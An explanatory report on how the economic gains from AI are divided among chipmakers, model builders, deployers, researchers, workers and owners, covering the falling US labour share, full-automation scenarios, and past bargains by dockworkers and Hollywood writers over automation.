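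Large companies that use AI may find it easier to keep the money it saves them. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites Babina and co-authors (2024), who found that US firms that invested more in AI grew faster. The gains went mostly to larger firms, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

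Application firms face competition from their own customers. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. The 40% margin that Tunguz assumed for application firms therefore looks optimistic for those whose products are easy to reproduce.

People who use chatbots may get far more value from them than they pay for. In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion of value in 2024 beyond what they paid. In an online experiment, they asked users how much they would have to be paid to go without these tools for a month. The average was $98, which they multiplied by 12 months and about 82 million users. The main companies building generative AI took in about $7 billion from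 it that year. A few people who ask for very large amounts can raise such an average considerably, and the estimate doesn't subtract the losses of workers whose jobs AI replaced.

### Cheaper models and the cost of switching

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Builders are still cutting prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 5% of its second-quarter sales. Deployers can still pay more in total if they move from chatbots to agents, which use many more tokens.

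*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what builders can charge. If an open-weight model handled the support cases equally well, the deployer would have no reason to pay a licence fee much higher than what it would cost to run that model itself. Marciniak notes that the performance gap between open-weight and leading closed models narrowed substantially in 2024. The best open-weight models are still some months behind, which matters less for routine support work than for difficult research.

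Running an open-weight model still requires chips. If models become cheap while chips stay scarce, Teece's argument implies that more of the profit will go to chipmakers and to companies that rent out computing power. Nvidia therefore benefits when good models are free. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

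Deployers may also find it expensive to change builders. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a customer adapts its data, security, procedures and staff training to one company's products. If the deployer in the example plans one year ahead and would have to spend 12,000 to move to an equally good system, its current builder can charge 1,000 a month more than the rival without losing the customer. Marciniak adds that models from different builders may run on the same cloud service or the same make of chip, so the market can look more competitive than it is.

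The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh thinks a few AI suppliers could end up like toll roads. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, Leigh (2026) observes that factories used to buy their own electrical machinery, whereas many businesses now get AI as a service from a small number of outside companies. A toll road can charge high prices only if drivers have no other good route. Chip suppliers currently fit that description better than model developers, who are cutting prices to win customers. But Nvidia's position is not completely secure, and the chipmaker expects its gross margin to slip from about 75% to 71–72% next quarter.

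### How much innovators usually keep

Innovators have historically kept only a tiny part of the value they create. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates their share at 2.2% in the United States between 1948 and 2001. He based this estimate on productivity and profits across all businesses outside farming. If innovators kept much of the benefit when productivity rose, prices would fall more slowly than costs and profits would grow. Nordhaus found that almost all of the cost savings went to customers through lower prices.

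He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the saving at first, and that competition reduces this share by about 20% a year. A simplified version of the calculation is:

share of lifetime value kept = 7% × *r* / (*r* + 20%)

Here *r* is the annual discount rate, which gives less weight to later gains. At 9%, the formula gives 2.2%. Customers benefit for as long as the innovation remains useful, but most of the innovator's profit comes in the first few years.

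In the ten-agent example, the system saves 14,500 a month after running costs if the displaced agents find equally productive work. The builder earns 2,500 of that after its own costs, or 17%, which is more than twice Nordhaus's starting share.

Nordhaus's figure may be too low for AI builders because it covers every source of productivity growth, including better management and ideas that nobody owns. It also covers a period when profits were a smaller part of the economy. US corporate profits have risen from 7.2% of national income in 1980 to 11.7%, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Competition may also reduce a builder's share more slowly than usual, because a new competitor must pay for an enormous amount of computing power. But competitors have often matched new AI models within months.

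Nvidia's profit is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's estimate. At its latest quarterly rate, the company earns about $260 billion a year. If that were only 7% of the value its chips create, the chips would create $3.7 trillion a year, more than a tenth the size of the US economy. McKinsey's survey shows no sign of gains on that scale. Nvidia probably captures an unusually large share of the value, and its customers are probably also paying now for benefits they expect later.

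### Engineers and owners

Nvidia's growth has earned its shareholders far more than it has added to the company's payroll. Nvidia spent $9.2 billion in the quarter on operating expenses, which include research, sales, administration and most of its employees' pay. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. Employees who own shares received some of that money, but the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of all the shares that American households hold, according to the Federal Reserve.

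Control of an AI company can also be separate from a claim on its profits. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special class of shares gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, but no right to profits. Employees get another class, which lets them vote on a few matters and also carries no right to profits, so they need ordinary shares as well to receive part of the profits.

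A few AI researchers have earned very large sums. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Less famous people are also highly paid. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's pay in shares averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

Builders can afford such pay because their computing bills are so large that a small technical improvement saves a great deal. A researcher who found a way to cut Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term computing by 1% would save it $50 million in one quarter. Few people have trained the most advanced models, much of what they know is tacit, and several rich companies want to hire them. A researcher with a $50 million offer from a competitor is in a strong position to negotiate. Researchers will keep this bargaining power only while AI systems can't do the same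 research.

Ordinary software developers are in a much weaker position. The median US developer earned about $133,000 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while Deitke's offer was worth more than 450 times that per year. AI is also taking over part of developers' work. In the McKinsey survey, 31% of respondents at large organisations said they were expanding their use of AI coding agents. An earlier version of the ADP payroll study found that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Some of the remaining work may move from software vendors to their customers, because a company that builds its own software still needs people to specify and check it.

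Patent research helps explain who inside an innovative firm gets a share of the money. In *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), Patrick Kline, Neviana Petkova, Heidi Williams and Owen Zidar linked US patent applications to the tax records of firms and their workers. They compared firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose applications it initially rejected. Most patents are worth little, so they used stock market reactions to other patents to predict which applications would be valuable.

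When the patent office allowed a valuable patent application, workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar the firm earned for its workers and owners combined. The share was about twice as high for workers who had been at the firm since the year of the application. Most of the gains went to men and to people in the top half of the pay range, and starting pay did not rise. Kline and co-authors conclude that firms share their gains with the senior workers who are most expensive to replace.

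Adding these workers' gains to the owners' profits would raise Nordhaus's figure from 2.2% to only about 3%, so customers would still receive nearly all of the value.

AI companies may share more or less than 30% with their employees. A patent protects an invention even if its inventor leaves, but model developers rely more on secrets their employees know, which should give those employees more bargaining power. Nvidia seems to share less. Over the past year its quarterly operating profit rose by $41.5 billion and its operating expenses by $3.4 billion. Even if all the extra expenses had been pay, employees would have received less than 8% of the combined increase. This excludes the rise in value of shares they already owned, which was probably worth more to many of them than their salaries.

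Kline and co-authors studied only people who worked for the innovating firm. If the builder in the ten-agent example shared its 2,500 the same way, its employees would get 750 and its owners 1,750. The six support agents would get none of it because they work for the deployer.

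## Does a falling labour share mean lower wages, and what if AI can do nearly all work?

If owners keep most of the gains from AI, the labour share should fall across the whole economy. In the United States, workers' share of what businesses produce had already fallen to 52.8% by the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960. The record low does not by itself mean that workers are worse off, because their pay can still rise if total output grows faster than their share falls.

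### What counts as labour income

The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of US gross domestic product (GDP). It leaves out government, non-profits and owner-occupied housing. Labour income includes benefits as well as wages, and the pay of chief executives and star AI researchers as well as that of ordinary workers. The share can therefore hold steady while ordinary workers' pay falls.

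Self-employed people's income is hard to classify because it is partly a wage and partly a return on their business. The Bureau assumes that they earn the same hourly wage as employees in the same sector. Suppose employees average 40 an hour, and a self-employed plumber makes 60,000 from 2,000 hours of work. The Bureau counts 80,000 as labour income, which is more than the plumber made. If a consultant makes 300,000 in the same number of hours, the Bureau also counts 80,000 as labour income and treats the other 220,000 as income from capital.

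A simpler measure divides employees' pay by gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. It doesn't count self-employed people's earnings as labour income, so it usually gives a lower figure. By this measure, labour's share was 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios. A year later it was 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half.

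Comparing levels of the labour share across different series can be misleading. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites a fall from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Those numbers must come from another series, because the Bureau's headline figure has never been above 66.2%.

All of these measures are also gross, meaning they include the output needed to replace worn-out equipment. Suppose a country produces 100, pays its workers 53 and spends 18 on replacing old machines. Labour's share is 53% of gross output but 65% of the 82 left to spend or save. If firms buy more equipment that wears out quickly, such as AI chips, labour's share of gross output can fall without making any owner richer.

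Measurement doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. In a November 2026 speech summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that changes in how statistics divide income between labour and capital account for part of it, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Phillips also quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that returns on capital outside finance have been unusually high since the pandemic. Equipment wearing out faster would not by itself explain those high returns.

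### Why the share has fallen

The labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, labour costs per unit rose by 1.4% in the US business sector, and prices rose by 4.7%:

1.014 / 1.047 ≈ 0.97

The labour share fell by about 3% of its value, or roughly 1.7 percentage points, in a single year. Output per hour rose by 2.1%, while hourly pay fell by 0.3% after adjusting for consumer prices. The prices businesses received also rose faster than the prices consumers paid. Profit per unit of output at corporations outside finance rose by 17.8%.

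Little of this looks like AI replacing workers. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restrained hiring after the pandemic. In Roytburg (2026), *'I don't think there's a floor'*, Daco also says that oil-driven inflation cancelled out workers' raises. GDN Online, reporting the August estimate, lists AI only as a potential recent factor, after weaker unions and globalisation. The timing also suggests causes other than AI, since Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001. But Barr also said that the decline had been particularly steep over the past year, and Daco's explanation is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

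AI can lower the labour share without replacing anyone, by raising profits. Nvidia's quarterly profit grew by about $33 billion in a year, around 0.4% of quarterly US GDP, although US statistics may not record all of that as domestic income. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, describes another way. Data centres use a lot of capital and employ few people. If money goes into them instead of into building houses and factories, demand for labour falls, and wages grow more slowly or even shrink.

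Krugman's argument depends on AI investment displacing other investment. If that investment draws in extra saving or money from abroad, the loss is smaller. Roytburg also cites a manager in Chicago who told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centres. Both accounts could be right, because building a data centre takes many more people than running one.

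The longer decline has at least five rival explanations, which Autor and Kausik list. They matter here because they have different implications for pay.

| Explanation | How it could lower the labour share | Likely effect on average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Machines take over tasks | Up or down |
| Globalisation | Labour-intensive work moves abroad | Down for competing workers, though goods get cheaper |
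| Market structure | Very profitable firms grow or raise prices | Down if they raise prices, perhaps up if they are more efficient |
| Weaker unions | Workers bargain for less of their firm's profit | Down |
| Demographics | Fewer young people start firms, and older firms may pay out less of their revenue | Unclear |

The explanations overlap. A company can move work abroad more easily if its workers have no union, and a company that automates well may come to dominate its industry. This makes it hard to say how much of the decline each one caused.

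### A smaller share of more output

The average wage is linked to the labour share by simple arithmetic:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

Between 1980 and late 2025, employees' share of US income fell from 58% to 51.4%. Average pay still rose, because output per worker grew by much more than the 13% needed to offset that fall. Axios calculates that returning to the 1980 share would give workers an extra $2 trillion a year, or about $12,000 each, assuming the economy would be just as large. But if the investment that lowered the share also made workers more productive, undoing it would shrink the economy.

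Axios notes that the median US household's income rose 39% after inflation between 1984 and 2024. This is imperfect evidence about wages, because a household's income also rises when more of its members work.

Autor and Kausik ask which labour share would give workers the highest average wage. They assume competitive markets and *constant returns to scale*, which means that doubling both labour and capital doubles output. Output per hour then depends only on *k*, the amount of capital for each hour worked, and on the technology, which they identify by its labour share *s*:

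w = s × y(k, s)

Here *w* is the hourly wage and *y* is output per hour. For any given *k*, some value of *s* gives the highest wage, and that value depends on nothing except *k*. This is Autor and Kausik's theorem, and the proof is short because the formula has no other variables. A higher labour share affects the wage in two ways:

rate of change of ln w = 1/s + rate of change of ln y

The first term is positive because workers get a larger share of output. The second is negative if technologies that use more labour produce less. When the labour share is above the level that maximises the average wage, the lost output outweighs the gain from a larger share, so automation that reduces the share raises the average wage.

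The Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard description of production, gives *y* = *k*^(1−*s*), so the wage is *s* × *k*^(1−*s*). The table shows the results when *k* is 10.

| Labour share | Output per hour | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.51 | 1.51 |
| 0.43 | 3.72 | 1.60 |
| 0.30 | 5.01 | 1.50 |
| 0.10 | 7.94 | 0.79 |

The wage peaks when the labour share is 1/ln *k*, or about 0.43. Starting from a share of 0.60, automation can raise the wage by about 6% before more automation lowers it. When the share falls to 0.10, workers earn about half as much as they did at the start, although output has more than tripled.

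Autor and Kausik fitted a more flexible version of this formula to US data from 1954 to 2019 and to shorter series from eleven other rich countries. They conclude that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) would raise the average wage by 2.4%. They calculate that the falling share produced about 16% of American wage growth over the period. In the other countries the share rose slightly, and they estimate that this held back wage growth by about 6%.

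### Dollars or thousands of dollars

The theorem is correct, but the estimates depend on the units of capital. If *k* is 1, then *k*^(1−*s*) is also 1, whatever the labour share. The formula therefore assumes that every technology, however automated, produces the same amount when each hour of work has one unit of capital. But a unit could be a dollar or a thousand dollars, and there is no economic reason to choose one over the other.

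Autor and Kausik's US estimate implies that *k* averaged about 180, so they seem to have measured capital in dollars. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year would then use equipment and buildings worth $324,000. The next table applies the Cobb–Douglas formula to that economy in different units, starting from a labour share of 60%.

| Unit of capital | *k* | Best labour share for wages | Effect on the wage of a 1% fall in the share |
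|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 180 | 19% | +2.1% |
| Hundreds of dollars | 1.8 | 100% | −0.6% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.18 | 100% | −2.0% |

Every row describes an economy with the same workers and machines, yet the effect of automation changes from a gain to a loss. The more flexible formula has the same flaw, because it also gives every technology the same output when *k* is 1, and the version fitted to US data is very close to Cobb–Douglas. Autor and Kausik's estimates are therefore poor evidence that the labour share is too high, or that its fall produced 16% of wage growth. Better evidence would compare how much real technologies produce from the same amounts of labour and capital.

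The calculation also holds capital per hour fixed. Automation can make capital more profitable and so encourage owners to invest, as Allen thinks it did in nineteenth-century Britain. Suppose automation lowers the labour share from 0.60 to 0.50 in the example where *k* starts at 10. With capital fixed, the wage rises from 1.51 to 1.58. If investors add capital until its return falls to its original level, *k* grows to about 25 and the wage reaches 2.49. Holding capital fixed therefore understates the wage gain in this case, but allowing it to grow doesn't solve the problem with the units.

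A stronger argument that automation eventually raises average wages doesn't need Autor and Kausik's formula. Competitive firms adopt a machine only if it lowers their costs at current wages. If investors then supply capital until its return falls back to the old level, and competition removes any extra profit, the saving has to reach workers as higher pay or lower prices. This takes time, and it applies only to the average worker, so a group whose expertise has become worthless can still lose.

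The argument also fails if firms aren't competitive. Autor and Kausik accept that wages would fall directly if the labour share were declining because firms had gained market power or were taking workers' rents. So we can't tell from the labour share alone whether workers are losing. Workers clearly did not gain in the year to mid-2026, when real pay slipped while productivity rose, but one year with an oil shock is weak evidence about the long run.

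### If machines could do every job

Capital growth raises wages as long as people are needed for some part of the work, because each new machine makes their labour more valuable. Once machines can do everything that people can, new machines only compete with workers, so capital growth stops raising wages even with perfect competition.

Suppose a machine can do any job for 1,000 a month, so no employer pays a person more than that. An economy with 100 people and 100 machines, each producing 1,000 a month, has a total output of 200,000 and a labour share of 50%. If owners build another 9,800 machines, output rises to 10 million and the labour share falls to 1%. People still earn 1,000 a month, but their wage has stopped growing with the economy.

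Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) reaches this outcome in a model where computing power can eventually do all valuable work. It separates *bottleneck* work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which does not. Producing energy is bottleneck work, while hospitality may be supplementary. As computing power grows, AI takes over all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but their wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, labour's share of income approaches zero.

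That wage could be higher or lower than today's. Better software pushes it down by reducing the computing power needed to match a person, while new uses for computing power push it up by making that power more valuable.

People could also keep producing for one another with the old methods, but this fallback is secure only for those who own the resources it requires. Much of what workers earn today depends on equipment and land that belong to others, and the owners might get a better return from running AI.

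In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh focus more on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do every task a person can. In their model, work consists of tasks of varying complexity, and AI masters the simpler ones first. Wages depend on whether automation, which leaves workers with fewer tasks, outpaces investment, which gives them more capital to work with.

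If there is no limit to how complex human work can become and AI advances slowly enough, investment can keep ahead of automation indefinitely and wages keep rising. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Korinek and Suh illustrate this with scenarios in which full automation takes 20 years or only 5. In the slower one, wages rise for years before they fall, so a long period of rising wages would not show that workers were safe. Wages can also fall well before full automation if AI takes over tasks faster than owners can build up capital.

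The wage "collapse" in this model can be consistent with the steady wage in the example of the machines. Just before full automation, people do the few remaining tasks that machines cannot, and a huge stock of capital depends on that work, so their pay can be extremely high. When the last of those tasks is automated, pay falls to the cost of a machine, which may or may not be lower than wages before AI.

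### What would stay scarce

The forecasts differ mostly because of what their authors assume people will still need, and whether anyone can make more of it.

| Assumption | Effect on wages | Effect on labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every job, and owners can keep building more | Settle at the cost of an equivalent machine | Approaches zero |
| Some human tasks always remain, and capital keeps pace with automation | Keep rising | Can stay above zero |
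| Automation outruns capital | Fall, perhaps temporarily | Falls |
| Land or energy is fixed, and machines need it too | May fall far | Falls, with more going to resource owners |
| People always spend a fixed share of income on human services | Rise with total income | Stops falling at that share |

Scarce land and energy are the most serious threat to wages in these models. If people and machines both need them, machine owners can bid up the price of things that people cannot live without. A worker's pay might buy far more software than before but less food or housing. Korinek and Suh find that such scarcity can worsen the decline in wages. Owners of the scarce resources would gain, even if they had no involvement in AI.

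Demand for human services works in the opposite direction. People may always want a human priest, judge or football player, even if a machine could perform as well. Suppose total income grows from 100 to 10,000 and people spend 10% of it on such services. Labour's share falls from 53% to 10%, but total pay rises from 53 to 1,000. If they spend only 1%, total pay rises to 100, and if they spend 0.1%, it falls to 10. Nobody knows which percentage is most realistic, because no society has been rich enough to test it. People's tastes may also change once they have grown up with machines that do these jobs well.

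Catalini, Hui and Wu, who described the codifier's curse, expect the main scarcity to be people's ability to check AI's work. Doing a task with AI gets cheaper as the price of computing falls, but checking the result takes human time. Pay would then depend less on a job's difficulty than on whether anyone can measure its results. Highly educated people whose work is easy to measure would earn close to the cost of computing, while people who could vouch for AI output and accept liability for mistakes would earn more.

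This prediction depends on the claim that AI cannot take over the checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI systems share blind spots, so one may approve another's mistake. Their argument is weaker in formal mathematics, where software can check the answers, and Cai makes the same exception. Catalini and colleagues also predict that firms will be tempted to skip checks they cannot afford, so firms might not pay for human checking even where it is needed.

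### Who would own the machines?

A labour share near zero would make ownership the main source of income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that this would remove an old limit on inequality. Thomas Piketty warned in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that fortunes tend to outgrow the economy when the return on capital exceeds economic growth. The usual reply is that as owners accumulate capital, they have to compete for workers, so returns fall and wages rise. Trammell and Patel accept that this held in the past, but argue that if machines can replace workers completely, capital can keep growing without lowering its return or raising wages.

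Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose one family has 1 million and another has 100,000, both earn 10% a year on their wealth, and neither earns a wage. The richer family reinvests its whole return, while the other has to spend half. After 20 years the richer family has about 6.7 million and the other about 265,000, so the richer family has gone from 10 times as wealthy to about 25 times. The gap would grow faster still if the richer family could invest in private AI companies that earned more than 10%. Trammell and Patel favour steeply progressive taxes on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't avoid them by moving it abroad.

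American wealth is already very unequal. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, reports that the richest tenth of households hold 59% of it and the bottom half less than 3%. In the November speech he used a different Federal Reserve survey, which put the top tenth's share at nearly three-quarters. Households between the middle and the top tenth own only 17% of publicly traded shares by value, and many have much of their wealth in their homes. Barr also points out that AI can help develop better AI, which could give the leading firms an unusually strong advantage.

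Critics dispute both the economics and the remedy. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) that people will continue to value what other people make and do, and that this will create work. If people spend enough on that work, labour's share won't approach zero and the problem is much smaller. Fortunes also don't compound forever, because owners spend money, give it away, divide it among heirs and make bad investments. But most of these limits are weaker if an AI can manage a fortune well and its owners can live extravagantly on a small part of it.

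Taxing capital has a drawback too, since it can discourage the investment that makes everyone richer. The drawback would be smaller if land or mineral rights earned most of the income, because a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. And in an economy a hundred times larger, even a low tax could pay for a comfortable life for everyone. A 2% tax would raise twice as much as the whole economy produces now. The difficulty might be persuading a government to collect the tax and share the proceeds.

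### Political power without work

Krugman warns that moving income from labour to capital can strain democracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, goes further, arguing that states and companies serve people's interests partly because they can't function without people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can fill these roles, people lose influence even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans to seize power.

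The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that make money without workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that gets its revenue from those companies has good reason to agree. Most US federal revenue now comes from taxes on people's earnings. A government funded by taxes on AI companies instead could lose the support of ordinary people at much less cost to its budget.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), named after the "resource curse". A ruler who lives on oil money has little financial reason to educate people or keep them healthy, because the state's income doesn't depend on their work. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentives. Autor and Kausik, who also draw the comparison, note that mineral-rich countries typically have low labour shares and poor records of democratic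 freedom, but that Norway invests its oil revenue in a public fund and remains a democracy.

Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a source of income that needs few workers. Researchers also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no sign that dependence on oil and minerals made them less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross finds that oil does harm democracy, but mainly since about 1980, after many governments had taken control of the profits from foreign companies. But oil states still need people to run hospitals, police the streets and fight wars. Full automation would remove that need, so evidence from oil may understate the danger to democracy.

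Retired people are a more hopeful precedent. They no longer work, yet governments in rich countries pay them large pensions, mainly because they vote. But most workers support pensions because they expect to need one, and taxes on current workers fund much of the cost. Voters in a fully automated economy would have the same legal rights as today's pensioners, but no majority of workers to support them. Their rights would depend on courts, police and armies continuing to obey the law when machines under somebody's control did some of their work.

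Being needed does not by itself give people power. Plantation owners depended on enslaved people, who had no political rights because their owners could force them to work. Workers gain leverage when they can refuse to work and their refusal harms their employers. Machines that can replace them take away that leverage. But AI assistants could help citizens follow what their government is doing, find allies and organise, provided that the assistants serve their users' interests and that the government or a few companies don't have far better ones.

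The labour share is a poor measure of this kind of power. If it fell to 10%, that 10% might go to a small group whose strike could stop the economy, or to millions of entertainers the economy could do without. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* don't establish how much work people would have to lose before governments stopped listening to them. But if bargaining power declines with the need for workers, people will find it easier to win a lasting claim on the income from AI while employers still need them.

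## What has given workers a share of the gains from automation?

Dockworkers on the US West Coast bargained for a claim on the gains from automation in 1960, before most of the machines that would replace them had arrived. At the time, they unloaded ships mostly by moving sacks, crates and barrels by hand. Their union, the ILWU, had won rules through years of strikes that limited how fast employers could make them work.

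### Selling the work rules

Work rules on the docks capped each sling load at 2,100 pounds and required eight men in the ship's hold, even when four could do the job. Carlsson, a local historian, describes in *Mechanization on the Waterfront* how four men would work while the other four drank coffee and played cards. If cargo arrived on pallets, dockers had to unpack it onto the dock and repack it.

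By the late 1950s Harry Bridges, the union's president, thought the union could delay machines but not stop them. Trucks and railways were also taking cargo from coastal shipping. In 1957 the union decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that dockers had in these rules (Keesling 1979, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*).

In the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers in the Pacific Maritime Association agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund paid for early retirement and other benefits. It also guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours a week if new methods, rather than a slump in trade, reduced the work. In return, employers could bring in machines, lift heavier loads and put as few as four men in a ship's hold.

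Carlsson estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, so the $29 million would mean workers received about 15% of the savings. But that share leaves out most of the rise in hourly wages, and Keesling's figures for general cargo show how much the omission matters.

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 23.8 million | 26.7 million | 12.0 million |
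| Cargo moved per hour | 0.84 tons | 1.17 tons | 4.70 tons |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.31 |

From 1960 to 1966, labour cost per hour on the docks rose by 43% and cargo per hour by 40%, so pay kept up with output. By 1977, dockers were moving 5.6 times as much cargo per hour as in 1960, for 3.8 times the hourly pay. Average hourly pay in the United States rose about 2.5 times over the same period, without adjusting for inflation. The remaining dockers did much better than most workers, although employers kept a growing part of the gain. The cargo figures somewhat overstate the gain, because containers moved much of the packing to inland warehouses.

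The Vietnam War kept the ports busy, so hours rose and the fund for guaranteeing dockers' paid hours accumulated $13 million. In 1966 the union paid most of this out in bonuses of $1,200 each and accepted a new contract with no guarantee. Hours then fell by a quarter in four years. Only after a 134-day strike in 1971–72 were dockers again guaranteed paid hours, at 36 a week. Employers financed the guarantee with a charge of $1 a ton on some container cargo.

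The 1960 agreement protected only "present fully registered" dockers and clerks. Casual workers, partially registered men and people who might have become dockers later had no claim on the fund. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a docker, objected that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" what earlier dockers had won.

Hoffer was right that the next generation bore some of the losses from the deal, but rejecting it would probably not have saved their jobs. Containers were so much cheaper that shippers would have looked for ways around the union. The agreement at least let the workforce shrink through retirement. In 1963, according to Air Freight News, the union even demanded forklifts, because employers were increasing the workload without mechanising.

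Employers paid because the ILWU could close every major port on the coast. San Francisco lost its cargo to Oakland, across the bay, but ILWU members worked there too. The union had more trouble with employers who hired crane operators as permanent staff instead of taking whoever the union's hiring hall sent. These "steady men" had less reason to support the other dockworkers. The long strike did not end the practice of hiring them.

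### Port contracts since 2002

West Coast dockers have continued to trade permission to automate for work and pay. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019) describes a 2002 contract that let employers replace clipboards with scanners and cameras and gave dockers the work the new equipment required. In 2008 the union recognised employers' right to use robotic terminals, and its members got the work of maintaining and repairing the machines.

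According to the employers' letter, dockers' jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach grew by more than 60% after 2002, and average annual pay rose from $107,781 to $171,110 by 2018, a rise of about 14% after inflation. This is weak evidence that automation helped, since only a few terminals had automated and traffic had grown. The employers were also making a case, because the local union branch was trying to block a permit for another automated terminal. At least some dockers therefore no longer thought the deal was a good one.

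The East Coast union, the ILA, has mostly tried to limit automation instead. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it won a 62% raise over six years. Fortune (2025) reports that the later deal on automation gives ports more freedom to introduce new technology but requires them to hire workers when they do, and prohibits full automation. The contract runs until September 2030.

Rules like these can cancel out the savings from automation. An older National Academies study of ports found that ships' gangs in the ILA's ports were two to three times as large as in most of the world, which left terminal operators with no savings to pass on to customers. In the ten-agent example, this would be like licensing the AI and keeping all ten agents. The jobs survive, but the employer has little reason to buy the next machine, and customers pay for the extra workers.

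A small group of workers can still have great leverage if it controls a gateway. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen, who check trucks and guard cargo, were negotiating a contract at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They were only 2% of the ports' workers, but MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reported that a strike would have disrupted terminals that handle more than half of the cargo. The two sides reached a tentative deal on 21 November, according to gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026).

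### Hollywood writers and the first draft

Film and television writers had no objection when word processors took over retyping, because the studio still needed a writer to produce the script. AI threatened to take over the script itself, and even bad AI drafts could have cut writers' pay, because the writers' contract sets a lower minimum fee for a rewrite than for an original screenplay. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024) puts the highest minimum for an original screenplay at just over $160,000 and the minimum for a rewrite at just over a quarter of that. A studio could have generated a poor draft, hired a writer to fix it and saved almost $120,000, although the writer might have had nearly as much work to do as before.

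The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike in 2023 over pay, staffing and AI. AI began as a minor demand, but Fortune (2023) reports that no issue resonated more during the 148-day strike. The resulting contract allows AI but limits how companies can use it. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that AI-generated text a company gives a writer doesn't count as existing material in setting the writer's fee and credit, so a writer who reworks an AI draft is treated as the screenplay's first writer and gets the full fee. Companies must also disclose any AI material they give writers, and they can't require writers to use AI. Writers may use it if the company agrees.

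The dockers sold control over the technology, whereas the writers let studios use AI but removed most of what they could gain by using it to cut fees. A studio can still gain from AI that makes better scripts or saves time. The Guild bargains with all the major studios together, so no studio gives its rivals an advantage by agreeing. But these terms help only people who get hired. They don't require studios to make more shows, and they don't cover producers who work outside the contract.

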